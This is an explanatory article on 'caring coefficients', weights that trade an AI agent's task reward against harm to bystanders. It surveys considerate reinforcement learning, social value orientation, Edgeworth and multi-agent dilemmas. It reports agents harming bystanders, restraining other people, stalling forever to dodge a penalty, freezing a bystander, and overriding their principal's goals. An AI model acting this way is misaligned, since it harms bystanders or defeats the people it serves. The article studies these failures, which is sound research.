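# Weighting an AI agent's own task reward against harm to bystanders

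## What is a caring coefficient?

A caring coefficient is a number in an artificial agent's objective that sets how much harm to outsiders counts against success at the agent's task. At zero, only the task counts. At one, a unit of harm to an outsider cancels a unit of success, and at ten it cancels ten units. The name comes from the computer science paper *Be Considerate* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2022), though economists have written down the same quantity since at least 1881. "Caring" refers only to this weighting, so an agent can have a coefficient of ten without feeling anything.

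Bystanders are people or other agents who are affected by an AI agent's actions but neither gave it the task nor agreed to the risk.

### An objective that covers only the task

Suppose a firm sends a delivery robot across town with a parcel. The robot can take a shortcut through a crowded market, take a detour along quieter streets, or give up the delivery. If the firm's engineers wrote an objective that rewards only fast delivery, the robot takes the shortcut and knocks over shoppers on the way, because hurting them doesn't lower its score.

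Alamdari and colleagues build on a 2016 warning by Dario Amodei and others that an objective about one aspect of the world "may implicitly express indifference over other aspects of the environment". They also repeat computer scientist Stuart Russell's example of a robot that is sent to fetch coffee and kills everyone standing between it and the counter.

Terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn by trial and error, make the problem precise. An *agent* observes the state of its surroundings and chooses actions. Its *policy* is the rule that maps each state to an action, or to a set of probabilities over actions. After each action the agent receives a *reward*, which is a number, and the *return* is the sum of rewards from some point onwards. Because outcomes depend partly on chance, training aims to maximize the *expected* return, the average over all possible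 outcomes. Designers often shrink later rewards by a *discount factor*, written γ, for each step of delay. *Task reward* is the score for the assigned objective, and it is the robot's only reward.

A *side effect* usually means anything the agent changes that its objective leaves out. Alamdari and colleagues define a negative side effect more narrowly, as one that impedes the future wellbeing or agency of others. The narrower definition matters because a side effect that everybody likes is no reason for caution, and the same change can help one person and hurt another. It also separates their approach from earlier ones, which mostly scored an agent on whether it could itself still reach other states or complete other tasks afterwards. Such a score would not penalize a robot that climbs stairs for blocking a wheelchair ramp.

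### The augmented reward

The remedy is to add the bystanders to the sum. Alamdari and colleagues consider one agent that learns, in a place that other people will use once it has finished. Their picture is a kitchen that students share, where the agent cooks first and the others come in afterwards. The agent can neither command these people nor bargain with them. Its reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ by action $a$ becomes

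$$
r_{\text{value}}(s,a,s') =
\begin{cases}
\alpha_1\, r_1(s,a,s') & \text{if } s' \text{ is not terminal}\\[4pt]
\alpha_1\, r_1(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\alpha_2 \displaystyle\sum_{V} P(V)\,V(s') & \text{if } s' \text{ is terminal.}
\end{cases}
$$

Here $r_1$ is the agent's original reward, which for the robot is the task reward. A terminal state is one that ends the episode, such as the moment the cook leaves the kitchen. Each $V$ is a value function that gives somebody else's expected future return from the state in which the agent left things. The agent may not know what is good for other people, so it considers several candidate value functions and assigns each a probability $P(V)$. The weights $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ are the caring coefficients.

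The second term arrives only at the end because, in this set-up, that is when the other people's turn begins. Add up the rewards over an episode of $T$ steps and the agent's total is

$$
\alpha_1 G + \alpha_2\, \gamma^{T} F(s_T),
$$

where $G$ is the discounted sum of its own rewards, $s_T$ is the state it leaves behind and $F$ is the probability-weighted sum from the formula above. The extra $\gamma$ in the formula has a simple job: it discounts the other people's returns as though they followed on directly from the agent's last step.

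Dividing the total by $\alpha_1$ rescales every policy's score by the same factor, which leaves their ranking unchanged as long as $\alpha_1$ is positive. When both weights are positive, only their ratio, $w = \alpha_2/\alpha_1$, affects which policy is best. For example, weights of 1 and 2 describe the same preferences as weights of 50 and 100. Alamdari and colleagues call both weights "caring coefficients", but it is simpler to fix the weight on task reward at 1 and use the name only for $w$. The caring coefficient is then the most task reward the agent will give up to spare bystanders one unit of loss.

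Some invented figures for the delivery robot show this at work. Say the shortcut earns 10 units of task reward and costs bystanders 5 units of welfare in all, the detour earns 8 and costs them 1, and giving up earns nothing and costs them nothing. With $w = 0$ the scores are 10, 8 and 0, so the shortcut wins. With $w = 1$ they are 5, 7 and 0, and the robot takes the detour. Tripling both weights turns the last three scores into 15, 21 and 0 and changes nothing about the choice. (The figures assume that task reward and welfare already share a unit, which is a large assumption.)

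### What goes inside the second term

The coefficient's meaning depends on what it multiplies. The sum in the formula is an expectation, which rewards the agent for helping and penalizes it for harming. Alamdari and colleagues offer two replacements. One uses only the worst case, the lowest $V(s')$ among the functions with nonzero probability. The other replaces $V(s')$ with $\min(V(s'), V(s_0))$, where $s_0$ is the agent's starting state. Under this rule, the agent loses reward for leaving people worse off than they were at the start but gains none for leaving them better off.

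The starting state serves here as a *baseline*, the state against which a bystander counts as harmed or helped. This baseline is crude because it includes losses the agent didn't cause, such as rain ruining a stallholder's afternoon while the robot is crossing the market. Other researchers have instead compared outcomes with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021) also point out in *Be Considerate*, the preprint of the same work, that under this rule an agent might still do damage and then just enough good to make up for it.

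The designer must also choose whether to sum or average the effects on bystanders. If each $V$ in the formula belongs to a different person and all have equal probability, the second term is an average, so with a hundred people in the market each person's loss is weighted by a hundredth of $\alpha_2$. Alamdari and colleagues also give a version in which each person has a separate coefficient and the agent sums the weighted returns, so a larger crowd counts for more. With a hundred shoppers, two designers could therefore both report a coefficient of 1 but differ a hundredfold in the weight they give each shopper's loss. The same choice arises in recent work on groups of learning agents. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026), each agent maximises its own reward plus a social term, and one of the three possible terms rises with the average outcome of the others.

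Separate coefficients also make favouritism possible, deliberate or not. *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) suggests one benign use, giving larger coefficients to people with lower expected returns.

Another version in the 2022 paper replaces welfare in the second term with the probability that the next person will be able to do what they came to do, such as open a storeroom whose key the agent has been using. With $\alpha_1 = 1$ and $\alpha_2 = 5$, and ignoring discounting, the agent will give up as much as 5 units of its own reward to take that person's chance of success from 0 to 1. Alamdari and colleagues call the weight a "budget" in this setting, a word that describes any caring coefficient well.

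One problem with using the kitchen formula for the delivery robot is that it covers only how people fare after the agent's task, while the robot hurts people during its task, as they go about their own business. For such cases, the 2021 preprint moves the second term into every step, so the agent receives a weighted share of the reward it believes others are getting at that moment. The agent must therefore guess other people's rewards at each step, rather than only forecast how they will fare afterwards.

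It also avoids giving the agent a reason never to finish. If the penalty for harm applies only when the episode ends, an agent that has done harm can postpone the penalty by continuing forever. Alamdari and colleagues prove that this cannot be optimal under three conditions: there is no discounting, every step has a negative reward, and at least one policy is sure to finish. A policy that might never finish then has an infinite expected loss, so any policy that is sure to finish is better. Without these conditions the incentive can remain, and they list this as a limitation of their method. A more basic limitation is that if the agent is wrong about what is good for people, a larger coefficient makes it pursue the wrong thing more strongly.

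### The same number in other fields

Game theorists, psychologists and roboticists all trade one party's payoff against another's, and they write the trade in several ways.

The simplest formula is the agent's own payoff plus $w$ times others' payoff, where $w$ is the caring coefficient. As on the altruism scale in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), an agent at 0 ignores others' welfare and an agent at 1 values it equally with its own. That paper's scale runs down to −1, where harm to others is worth as much to the agent as its own gain. The formula also allows negative values, and Alamdari and colleagues warn that someone could deliberately set a coefficient to diminish other people's wellbeing. *Social Preferences and Cooperation* (2026), which uses a single altruism parameter in a game-theoretic model, assumes agents are not spiteful. Some authors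 keep two free weights. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026), for example, uses α times own reward plus β times others' reward, so $w = \beta/\alpha$.

A second form is a mix whose weights sum to one: $(1-b)$ times own payoff plus $b$ times others' payoff. Dividing by $1-b$ gives

$$
w = \frac{b}{1-b}, \qquad b = \frac{w}{1+w}.
$$

It is easy to confuse this with the mix that Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2011), in *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games*, use to study congestion and cost-sharing. Their players minimise $(1-a)$ times their own cost plus $a$ times the *social* cost. When the social cost is the sum of everyone's costs, it includes the player's own, and the expression simplifies:

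$$
(1-a)\,C_{\text{own}} + a\,(C_{\text{own}} + C_{\text{others}}) = C_{\text{own}} + a\,C_{\text{others}}.
$$

So $a$ equals $w$ in this mix. Setting it to 0.5 gives others half weight here and equal weight in the previous mix, although the two formulas look nearly identical.

The third form is an angle. Social value orientation, or SVO, is a measure from psychology of how someone weighs their own payoff against other people's. Crosato, Shum and colleagues (2022), in *Interaction-aware Decision-making for Automated Vehicles using Social Value Orientation*, put it into the reward of a simulated self-driving car that meets a pedestrian crossing the road. The car maximises

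$$
\cos(\theta)\,U_{\text{self}} + \sin(\theta)\,U_{\text{other}},
$$

and dividing by the cosine gives $w = \tan\theta$.

| Coefficient $w$ | Mix $b$ | SVO angle θ | Label in the literature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0° | "entirely selfish", "individualistic" |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 26.6° | |
| 1 | 0.50 | 45° | "entirely altruistic" in game theory |
| 2 | 0.67 | 63.4° | |
| 10 | 0.91 | 84.3° | |
| no finite value | 1 | 90° | "fully altruistic" on the SVO scale |

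Every coefficient above 1 falls in the upper half of the angle's range, between 45° and 90°. Moving from 80° to 85° doubles the weight on others, from about 5.7 to about 11.4, while moving from 45° to 50° raises it by less than a fifth.

The labels in the last column can mislead because the papers define full altruism differently. For Chen and colleagues, an "entirely altruistic" player counts others' costs as much as its own, and they exclude higher weights because they take altruism to mean caring about others at most as much as about oneself. For Crosato and colleagues, "fully altruistic" means 90°, where the cosine is zero and the agent's own payoff drops out of the sum. At equal weight, the delivery robot takes the detour, but at 90° it gives up, because the detour still does bystanders one unit of harm and the parcel counts for nothing. Even if a harmless route opened up, the robot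 would have no reason to prefer delivering the parcel.

### Edgeworth's coefficient

The economist F. Y. Edgeworth described this idea long before reinforcement learning, in a footnote on page 53 of *Mathematical Psychics* (1881), while discussing how two parties settle a bargain. He proposed that if one party, X, has some sympathy with the other, then in a calm moment X tends to maximise P + λΠ rather than P alone, where P is X's own utility and Π is the other party's. He called λ the coefficient of effective sympathy, and it plays the same role as $w$.

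Two self-interested bargainers could settle on any deal that no change would improve for both of them. Edgeworth calls this range of deals the contract curve. As the coefficients rise, he says, sympathy shortens the curve from both ends, because each party now minds the deals that are ruinous for the other. When both coefficients reach 1, the parties are maximising the same sum, P + Π, and the curve has shrunk to a point, the settlement with the greatest total utility.

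The fourth appendix to *Mathematical Psychics* (pages 102 to 104) extends the idea beyond bargaining. Edgeworth describes a person between pure egoism and pure utilitarianism, for whom a neighbour's happiness "counts for a fraction", and he thinks the fraction shrinks with social distance. He was therefore giving each bystander a separate coefficient 140 years before the work on AI agents. Fontaine (2006) writes in *From Philanthropy to “Altruism”*, a history of how economists came to study unselfish behaviour, that Kenneth Boulding in a sense revived these coefficients in 1962 to explain charitable giving.

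### Whose reward the agent gives up

Edgeworth's P is X's own pleasure, so X is worse off with less of it, and accepting less is a sacrifice. The first term in an AI agent's objective, the task reward, usually represents what someone else wants. The agent's *principal* is whoever assigned the task, either the user on whose behalf the agent acts or the deployer, the person or firm that configures the agent and puts it to use.

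The 2021 preprint describes agents that range from "selfish" to "selfless". These labels describe the formula accurately, but they are misleading about who bears the loss. When the delivery robot gives up, the customer goes without the parcel and the firm loses a sale. When a self-driving car brakes for a pedestrian, its passengers arrive later. An agent at the "self-sacrificing" end gives up its principal's goals, much as an employee might give away the firm's money.

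Setting the caring coefficient $w$ to zero is not neutral, because bystanders are then harmed for the principal's convenience without being asked. The principal would also accept giving bystanders some weight. Most firms do not want their robots to trample shoppers, and engineers who left shoppers out of the objective overlooked something the firm wants. Alamdari and colleagues present their method as a safeguard for such incomplete objectives. Raising $w$ to the value the principal would endorse on reflection corrects the statement of the task. Raising it further overrides the principal to protect people the principal would have let the robot harm, which needs a different kind of justification.

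## What does an agent do as the weight on bystanders rises from nothing to self-sacrifice?

An agent's behaviour changes in jumps as its caring coefficient rises. Between jumps its behaviour stays the same, so an agent can behave identically under two coefficients that differ tenfold.

### Two switches in the delivery example

Take some new figures, this time in minutes. If the robot gives up, the customer has to fetch the parcel. Compared with that, the shortcut saves the customer 10 minutes and costs pedestrians 6, because they have to jump aside and pick up their shopping. The detour saves 8 minutes and costs pedestrians 1. Giving up saves nothing and costs nothing. (Using minutes on both sides postpones the question of how to convert a bruise into delivery time.)

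Each option's score is the time it saves the customer minus $w$ times the time it costs pedestrians:

$$
S_{\text{shortcut}} = 10 - 6w, \qquad S_{\text{detour}} = 8 - w, \qquad S_{\text{give up}} = 0.
$$

The shortcut scores 2 points more than the detour at $w = 0$, but each increase in $w$ lowers its score six times as much. The two tie when $10 - 6w = 8 - w$, which gives $w = 0.4$. The detour then scores higher until $w = 8$, where $8 - w = 0$. Above that, the robot gives up the task.

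| Coefficient $w$ | Shortcut | Detour | Give up | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 8 | 0 | shortcut |
| 0.4 | 7.6 | 7.6 | 0 | tie |
| 1 | 4 | 7 | 0 | detour |
| 4 | −14 | 4 | 0 | detour |
| 8 | −38 | 0 | 0 | tie |
| 10 | −50 | −2 | 0 | give up |

The robot switches to a less harmful option when $w$ exceeds the task reward it would lose divided by the harm it would avoid. Switching from the shortcut to the detour loses 2 minutes and avoids 5, so the robot does it when $w$ exceeds 2/5, or 0.4. Switching from the detour to doing nothing loses 8 and avoids 1, so the robot does it when $w$ exceeds 8.

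Someone who watches the robot take the detour therefore learns only that its coefficient is between 0.4 and 8. This matters because engineers often set such weights by watching how the robot behaves. *Learning Social Robot Navigation By Sensing Human Legs* (2026), for example, describes a robot that moves among pedestrians, whose reward weights were chosen empirically in preliminary training runs. If a robot behaves well in such runs, its designers have found one acceptable value but can't tell how close it is to a value that would change the robot's behavior.

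An error in the robot's estimate of harm is more likely to change its route when $w$ is close to a value where the robot switches routes. At $w = 1$, the robot takes the detour as long as it expects the shortcut to cost pedestrians more than 3 minutes, so it can underestimate the true figure by almost half without changing its route. At $w = 0.41$, it goes through the market if it estimates 5.8 minutes instead of 6.

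The coefficients at which the robot switches also depend on which options are open. If roadworks close the detour, the robot must choose between the shortcut and giving up, and it switches from the first to the second at 10/6, or about 1.7. A robot with a coefficient of 1, which takes the detour when it is open, now drives through the market.

The same geometry holds for any objective that is a weighted sum. Each policy's score is a straight line when plotted against the weight, and the best available score at each weight lies on the highest line (*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, 2014). The Pareto front is the set of policies for which no alternative does better on one objective without doing worse on another. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (Luo and Pappas, 2026) shows that, in problems with finitely many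 states and actions, neighbouring corners of the front are policies without randomness that differ in what they do in just one state. An agent with thousands of states may therefore make many small switches as $w$ rises, and the harm it does could fall almost smoothly. The delivery robot's jumps are large partly because it has only three options.

### Small costs and large benefits

Alamdari and colleagues tested their caring coefficient in gridworlds, simulated maps on which an agent moves one square at a time, usually losing 1 unit of reward per step. Four of the tests take place in the shared kitchen, with a weight of 1 on both the cook's reward and the next person's. They compared this cook with two others. One has only its task reward. The other, based on earlier work by Victoria Krakovna and others, values the kitchen's future usefulness as if the cook itself would be the future user.

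Each cell below gives the extra steps for the cook, then for the next person.

| Task | Task reward only | Imagines itself as next user | Considers the actual next user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salad | 0, impossible | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Peanut | 0, impossible | 1, impossible | 2, 0 |
| Salt | 0, impossible | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Cookies | 0, 0 | 1, −2 | 1, −2 |

In the salad task, the remaining food spoils unless the cook takes one step to close the fridge. In the cookies task, the cook can take one step to turn on an oven it doesn't need, which saves the next person two steps of preheating. By the rule above, this is worthwhile once $w$ passes 0.5. Being considerate never takes more than two steps, and in three of the four tasks the next person can't cook at all unless the cook is considerate.

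In the peanut task, the next person has an allergy, so the cook must disinfect the kitchen, which takes two steps, instead of just cleaning it, which takes one. A cook that imagines itself as the next user has no allergy, so it cleans and leaves. No coefficient can fix this, because the cook already estimates that a clean kitchen is perfect. The salt task has a milder version of this mistake, where a tall cook puts the salt on the top shelf and a shorter person needs an extra step to get it.

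### When the agent gives up too much

In the kitchen tests, the weight was always 1. In a 2021 preprint, Alamdari and colleagues varied it in Craft-World, a gridworld inspired by Minecraft. Two agents enter one after the other, and each has to make a box in a factory that needs a key, but there is only one key. The researchers trained the first agent 700 times, raising the weight from 0 to 7 in steps of 0.01.

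When the coefficient is zero, the first agent leaves with the key and the second can't make its box. With a small positive coefficient, the first agent returns the key on its way out and loses little or no reward. As the coefficient rises, it gives up more of its own reward. Eventually it carries extra wood to the factory for the second agent, which lowers its reward by 12 units on top of what it loses for the steps. The second agent gains less than that, so the average reward of the two agents falls. Alamdari and colleagues conclude that too much caring does not maximize the collective's reward.

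With two parties, the turning point is $w = 1$, where the agent maximises the total of its own reward and the other agent's, so no other weight can produce a higher total. Above 1, the agent will accept a loss of more than one unit to give the other agent one.

In a second version of Craft-World, which appears only in the 2021 preprint, both agents move at the same time and the option of carrying extra materials is gone. The results match the delivery arithmetic closely:

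| Coefficient $w$ | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.011 | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| 0.011 to 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| above 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 |

The first switch comes at a coefficient of about 0.011, or 1/90, when the first agent begins taking one extra step to return the key, which spares the second agent 90 units. The second switch comes at 1, when the first agent begins letting the other use the key first, so it loses 8 units and the other gains 8. Raising the coefficient ninetyfold between the two switches has no effect on behavior. Total reward increases only at the first switch, since the gain and loss at the second are equal.

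### The garden and the key store

Self-sacrifice is more striking in the garden test. The agent and two other people, Alice and Bob, each need to walk to an exit, and the shortest path crosses Alice's flowers. Alice loses 20 units whenever someone walks on them. Alamdari and colleagues keep the weights on the agent's own reward and Bob's at 1 and vary only the weight on Alice's. At 0 the agent tramples the flowers, and at 1 it walks around them. At 10 it loses 50 units to build a fence, and Bob then has to take the long way too.

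The agent was already walking around the flowers at a weight of 1, so the fence is there to stop Bob. The fence means a loss of 50 units plus Bob's extra steps and saves Alice 20, so it is worthwhile only when the weight on Alice is somewhat above 2.5. The unweighted total for the three of them is at least 30 units lower with the fence. The test also shows that an agent has a reason to restrain other people as well as itself if its second term covers everything that happens to Alice.

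In the key-store test, the agent fetches a key, collects a package from a locked mail room and must then leave the key in one of three places. Five people are equally likely to need the key next, but some of them can't enter certain rooms. The second term is the next person's chance of success.

| Coefficient $w$ | Where the agent leaves the key | Share of people who can reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Room 1, the nearest | 40% |
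| 5 | Room 2 | 80% |
| 25 | the common area, far away | 100% |

With a coefficient of 5, the agent will walk up to two extra steps to raise the next person's chance of reaching the key from 40% to 80%, but only one more to raise it from 80% to 100%. The common area is evidently further than that, so the only one of the five people who can't enter Room 2 loses out. When the second term is an average, the person who is hardest to accommodate is the last to benefit from a higher coefficient.

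What the coefficient multiplies can matter as much as its size. In another test, Alamdari and colleagues gave six agents a doll to play with one after another, and kept the first agent's coefficient at 10 while changing the term it multiplied. When that term was the others' average return, the first agent left the doll near the majority. When it was their worst-case return, the agent left the doll where the furthest player had the shortest walk. When the term counted only losses relative to the start, the agent returned the doll to where it had found it, because leaving it anywhere else would have hurt one of the others. Without the term, the agent took the doll away with it. An earlier workshop paper by Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, *Avoiding Negative Side Effects by Considering Others*, describes the same choices at a coefficient of 5, which is consistent with behavior not changing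 between 5 and 10.

### Never finishing, and negative weights

Under the kitchen formula, a large enough coefficient can make it worthwhile for an agent never to finish. Suppose a cook has already spoiled food worth 5 units to the next person, loses 1 unit for every step it stays, and discounts each later step by a factor of 0.99. Staying forever costs it

$$
1 + 0.99 + 0.99^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1 - 0.99} = 100.
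$$

Leaving carries a penalty of 1 for the last step plus $0.99 \times 5w$ for the spoiled food. At $w = 20$, this equals the penalty for staying forever. Above that, the cook does best by standing in the kitchen forever, which doesn't save the food and keeps everyone else out.

The proof by Alamdari and colleagues that an agent will finish assumes no discounting, so it doesn't cover this cook. Their experiments also used no discounting and generally subtracted 1 unit of reward per step, so their agents had no reason to delay finishing. Designers who discount later rewards need to check whether their agents have an incentive to delay.

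When the weight is below zero, the agent counts harm as a benefit, though its choice may not change at first. With $w = -1$, the delivery robot scores the shortcut at 16, the detour at 9 and giving up at 0, so it takes the shortcut, just as it would at zero. Suppose it could also weave through the thickest part of the crowd, saving the customer 9 minutes and delaying pedestrians by 10. A robot that ignored pedestrians would never choose this route, since the ordinary shortcut is faster. Once $w$ drops below −0.25, the robot chooses it, delivering the parcel later in order to cause pedestrians more harm.

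*Impact of Collective Behaviors of Autonomous Vehicles on Urban Traffic Dynamics* (Akman, Psarou and colleagues, 2025) tested negative weights in a traffic simulation of Csömör, a small town in Hungary. The simulation started with 1,200 human drivers, then replaced about a third with self-driving cars that learned which routes to take. "Competitive" cars tried to shorten their own journeys and lengthen those of human drivers, giving the second aim half as much weight as the first ($w = -0.5$). "Malicious" cars gave their own journeys no weight, as self-sacrificing cars would, but tried to delay the humans rather than help them. The self-driving cars shortened their own travel times by up to 5%, and the effect on human drivers varied with the weights. Whenever the cars' reward included their own travel time, they had shorter journeys than the humans.

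### Imagining oneself in the other's place

Alamdari and colleagues gave their agents other people's value functions. Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019) had earlier tried, in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, to have a robot estimate another agent's welfare from its own value function. The robot first learns how much each situation is worth to itself. It then constructs a situation in which it and the other agent have swapped places, and uses what that situation would be worth to itself as an estimate of the other's welfare. A "selfishness" setting $\beta$ multiplies the robot's own value and $1 - \beta$ multiplies the other's, so the caring coefficient is $w = (1-\beta)/\beta$. Selfishness settings of 1, 0.5 and 0.25 correspond to caring coefficients of 0, 1 and 3.

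In one test, the robot shares a room with a cat that wanders at random. The robot earns 1 unit for each step it survives, up to 500. When the two collide, their relative positions decide which one is harmed. The cat is the only danger to the robot and leaves the room if harmed, so selfish robots hurt it more often and survived longer. Less selfish robots learned more slowly but eventually found ways to survive without harming the cat.

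In the other test, a robot and a human collected nine batteries. Each one's first battery was worth 1 unit, the second 0.9, the third 0.8, and so on. They ended up closest to equal when the robot's selfishness was 0.5. At 1 the robot hoarded batteries, and at 0.25 it ended up with fewer than the human. The result at 0.5 is expected, because with diminishing returns an agent that weighs both sides equally does best by sharing roughly evenly.

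The method works only where the other agent's interests resemble the robot's. Bussmann and colleagues point out that a robot may value plugging itself into a wall socket, but a cat does not. The cook in the peanut task went wrong in the same way. Bussmann and colleagues also had to program the swap by hand, and they let the robot know where the cat was even when the robot couldn't see it.

### Assistants that take away a bystander's control

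These experiments measure harm as lost reward, but a bystander can also lose control over what happens next. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) studies an AI assistant that helps one user while a bystander moves around the same space. The paper measures each person's *empowerment*, which is how strongly the person's actions affect where they end up. Formally, it is the mutual information between someone's actions over the next few steps and the state that follows. A person who ends up in the same place whatever they do has zero empowerment.

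Write $J_B(\pi)$ for the bystander's empowerment added up over an episode, with later steps discounted, when the assistant follows policy $\pi$. The bystander's loss is then

$$
D_B = J_B(\pi_{\text{ref}}) - J_B(\pi_A),
$$

where $\pi_A$ is the policy the assistant has learned and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference policy. In the experiments the reference is an assistant that acts at random. If $D_B$ is positive, the assistant has disempowered the bystander.

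Yang and colleagues generated 100 small maps with walls and movable boxes for each of four types of assistant. They trained each type in two ways, either to maximise the user's empowerment or to infer the user's goal and help with it. Neither objective includes the bystander, so the caring coefficient is zero throughout. The table gives the share of maps in which the bystander lost empowerment.

| What the assistant can do | Maximises user's empowerment | Infers user's goal |
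|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Greater ability did not always mean more harm. Yang and colleagues suggest that an assistant that can move any box gets in the bystander's way less often because it has more ways to help the user. The ability to freeze the bystander had opposite effects under the two objectives. The researchers suspect that the goal-inferring assistant treats the bystander's movements as noise and freezes the bystander to remove that noise. The other assistant expects the bystander to move at random and plans for it.

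The rates don't show how often this would happen outside the simulation, because the program that generated the maps put boxes around the user's starting point so that the user would need help. The rates also depend on the comparison with an assistant that acts at random. In one map, the bystander starts out trapped in a corner and the assistant never moves the box. This counts as disempowerment because a random assistant would sometimes have moved the box by accident, even though an assistant that did nothing would have left the bystander just as stuck.

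Yang and colleagues then added the bystander's empowerment to the assistant's objective with the same weight as the user's, a caring coefficient of 1. They tested this on 110 other maps, in 106 of which an assistant that served only the user had disempowered the bystander. The new objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 maps and made no significant difference in the rest. Across all 106, the bystander's reward rose significantly and the user's fell significantly. Since they tested only equal weights, it is unclear whether a higher coefficient would have helped in the other 48%, or whether a lower one would have protected bystanders while reducing the user's reward less. They write that there is "no ground truth as to who to prioritize".

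### Simple worlds and predictable people

Apart from the traffic simulation, all of these experiments used gridworlds. Gridworlds suit them because the agent can learn a nearly perfect policy and the researchers can see exactly where its behaviour switches. In a city, a robot's training is never complete and its estimates of harm are rough. Two robots with the same coefficient could behave differently because one had trained for longer, as the less selfish robots did with the cat. Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that they have no method for realistically estimating what other people value, and that different agents' rewards may differ greatly in size.

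The bystanders are simpler still. The next cook follows a fixed policy, the cat wanders at random, and the bystander in the study by Yang and colleagues follows a route-planning program that never learns from being blocked. None of them adapts to the agent's behavior, but real people do. Suppose pedestrians along the detour learn that the robot always stops for them and start stepping out in front of it, so that the detour saves the customer 5 minutes instead of 8. The robot now switches from shortcut to detour at $w = 1$ instead of 0.4, and a robot with $w = 0.8$ goes back to the market.

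## Does more caring always help when many agents share an environment?

Pedestrians adapt when they learn that a robot always stops for them, and human drivers and other firms' robots also adjust to what an agent does. The effect of raising an agent's caring coefficient therefore depends partly on how others respond. A coefficient of about 0.5 is enough to spare everyone a bad outcome in some shared environments, but in others, caring agents can leave the group worse off than selfish ones would.

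### How much caring a dilemma needs

Two delivery robots from rival firms share a loading bay. Each can clear away its crates (cooperate) or leave them in the way (defect). Each cell gives the first robot's task reward, then the second's.

| | Second cooperates | Second defects |
|---|---|---|
| First cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| First defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is the prisoner's dilemma, game theory's standard example of a conflict between individual and common interests. With a coefficient of zero, each robot earns 1 more by defecting, whatever the other does. Both therefore defect and earn 1 each, although they would have earned 2 each if both had cooperated.

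Now let each robot maximise its own reward plus $w$ times the other's. Against a robot that cooperates, cooperating scores $2+2w$ and defecting scores 3. Against a robot that defects, cooperating scores $3w$ and defecting scores $1+w$. Both comparisons give the same threshold:

$$
2+2w \ge 3 \iff w \ge 0.5, \qquad\quad 3w \ge 1+w \iff w \ge 0.5.
$$

At a weight of 0.5 or more, cooperating is a best reply whatever the other robot does, so neither robot has to trust the other. The threshold is again the reward a robot gives up divided by the benefit to others, here 1/2.

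Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, define this threshold as a property of the game. They add α times the sum of everyone's payoffs to each player's own payoff. The *selfishness level* is the smallest α at which an outcome with the highest possible total payoff is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing alone. The loading-bay game has a selfishness level of 1. Because the sum includes the player's own payoff, the equivalent caring coefficient is $w = \alpha/(1+\alpha)$, which is 0.5 for this game.

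The threshold can rise or fall as the group grows. If a player gives up $c$ to cooperate and each of the other $n-1$ players gains $b$, the formula from Apt and Schäfer converts to $w = c/(b(n-1))$, which falls as the group grows. The threshold rises in a public goods game where players pay into a fund that doubles their money and splits it equally among everyone. With four players, someone who pays in 1 gets 0.5 back and gives the others 1.5 in total, so contributing is worthwhile once $w$ reaches $1/3$. With a hundred players, the threshold is about 0.49.

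Some games, such as the tragedy of the commons, in which people overuse a shared resource, have an infinite selfishness level, but the loss from selfishness can still be small. Suppose two boats fish the same lake for $x$ and $y$ hours, and every hour yields a catch of $1-x-y$. At the best total, a little extra fishing helps the boat that does it and barely changes the total, so only $w = 1$ completely removes the temptation to overfish. The boats get 89% of the best total when they are selfish and 98% at $w = 0.5$.

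### Measuring the threshold in learned games

Nobody can solve most games that learning agents play with pen and paper. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, therefore estimate the threshold by training. Each of their agents keeps a share $s$ of its own reward and divides the rest equally among the other $n-1$ agents. The *self-interest level* is the largest share that agents can keep while still preferring to cooperate. In terms of the caring coefficient,

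$$
w = \frac{1-s}{(n-1)\,s}.
$$

The researchers started with one agent and added others, each learning only from its own reward. They then lowered $s$ in steps and continued training at each step. Starting with selfish agents makes the test demanding because they have to unlearn habits. The estimate is the largest $s$ at which the group's total reward is not statistically worse than the best total at any $s$.

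Seven agents played each of the two games in the table. In Commons Harvest, they pick apples, which grow back more slowly as a patch empties and never return once it is bare. In Clean Up, apples grow only if an agent leaves the orchard to clean a river.

| Game | Self-interest level | Caring coefficient needed |
|---|---|---|
| Commons Harvest | 0.29 to 0.33 | 0.33 to 0.4 |
| Clean Up | 0.25 to 0.29 | 0.4 to 0.5 |

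In Commons Harvest, the average total rose from 295 to 540 when the coefficient went from 0.33 to 0.4, and higher coefficients did not increase it further. The Clean Up estimate is less certain. The total was lower at 0.4 than at 0.5, with a p-value of 0.06, and Willis and colleagues count this as a real difference because their cutoff is 0.1. With the more common cutoff of 0.05, the coefficient needed would be between 0.33 and 0.4, as in Commons Harvest. Each estimate is based on five training runs.

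The number of agents mattered as well. In Commons Harvest, groups of two to four selfish agents preserved the apples, while groups of five to seven stripped the patches bare. A firm that tests three robots together could conclude that they need no caring coefficient, then find that they need one after it adds four more.

A third game, Externality Mushrooms, turned out not to be a dilemma. Its mushrooms reward either the agent that eats them or the whole group, and eating one kind makes more of that kind grow. In the long run, even a selfish agent benefits from eating the kind that rewards everybody. When agents shared rewards, their total reward fell slightly.

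### How caring can preserve a bad arrangement

A finite selfishness level guarantees only that a good outcome can last once agents reach it. Bad outcomes can also last, and caring can make them harder for agents to leave.

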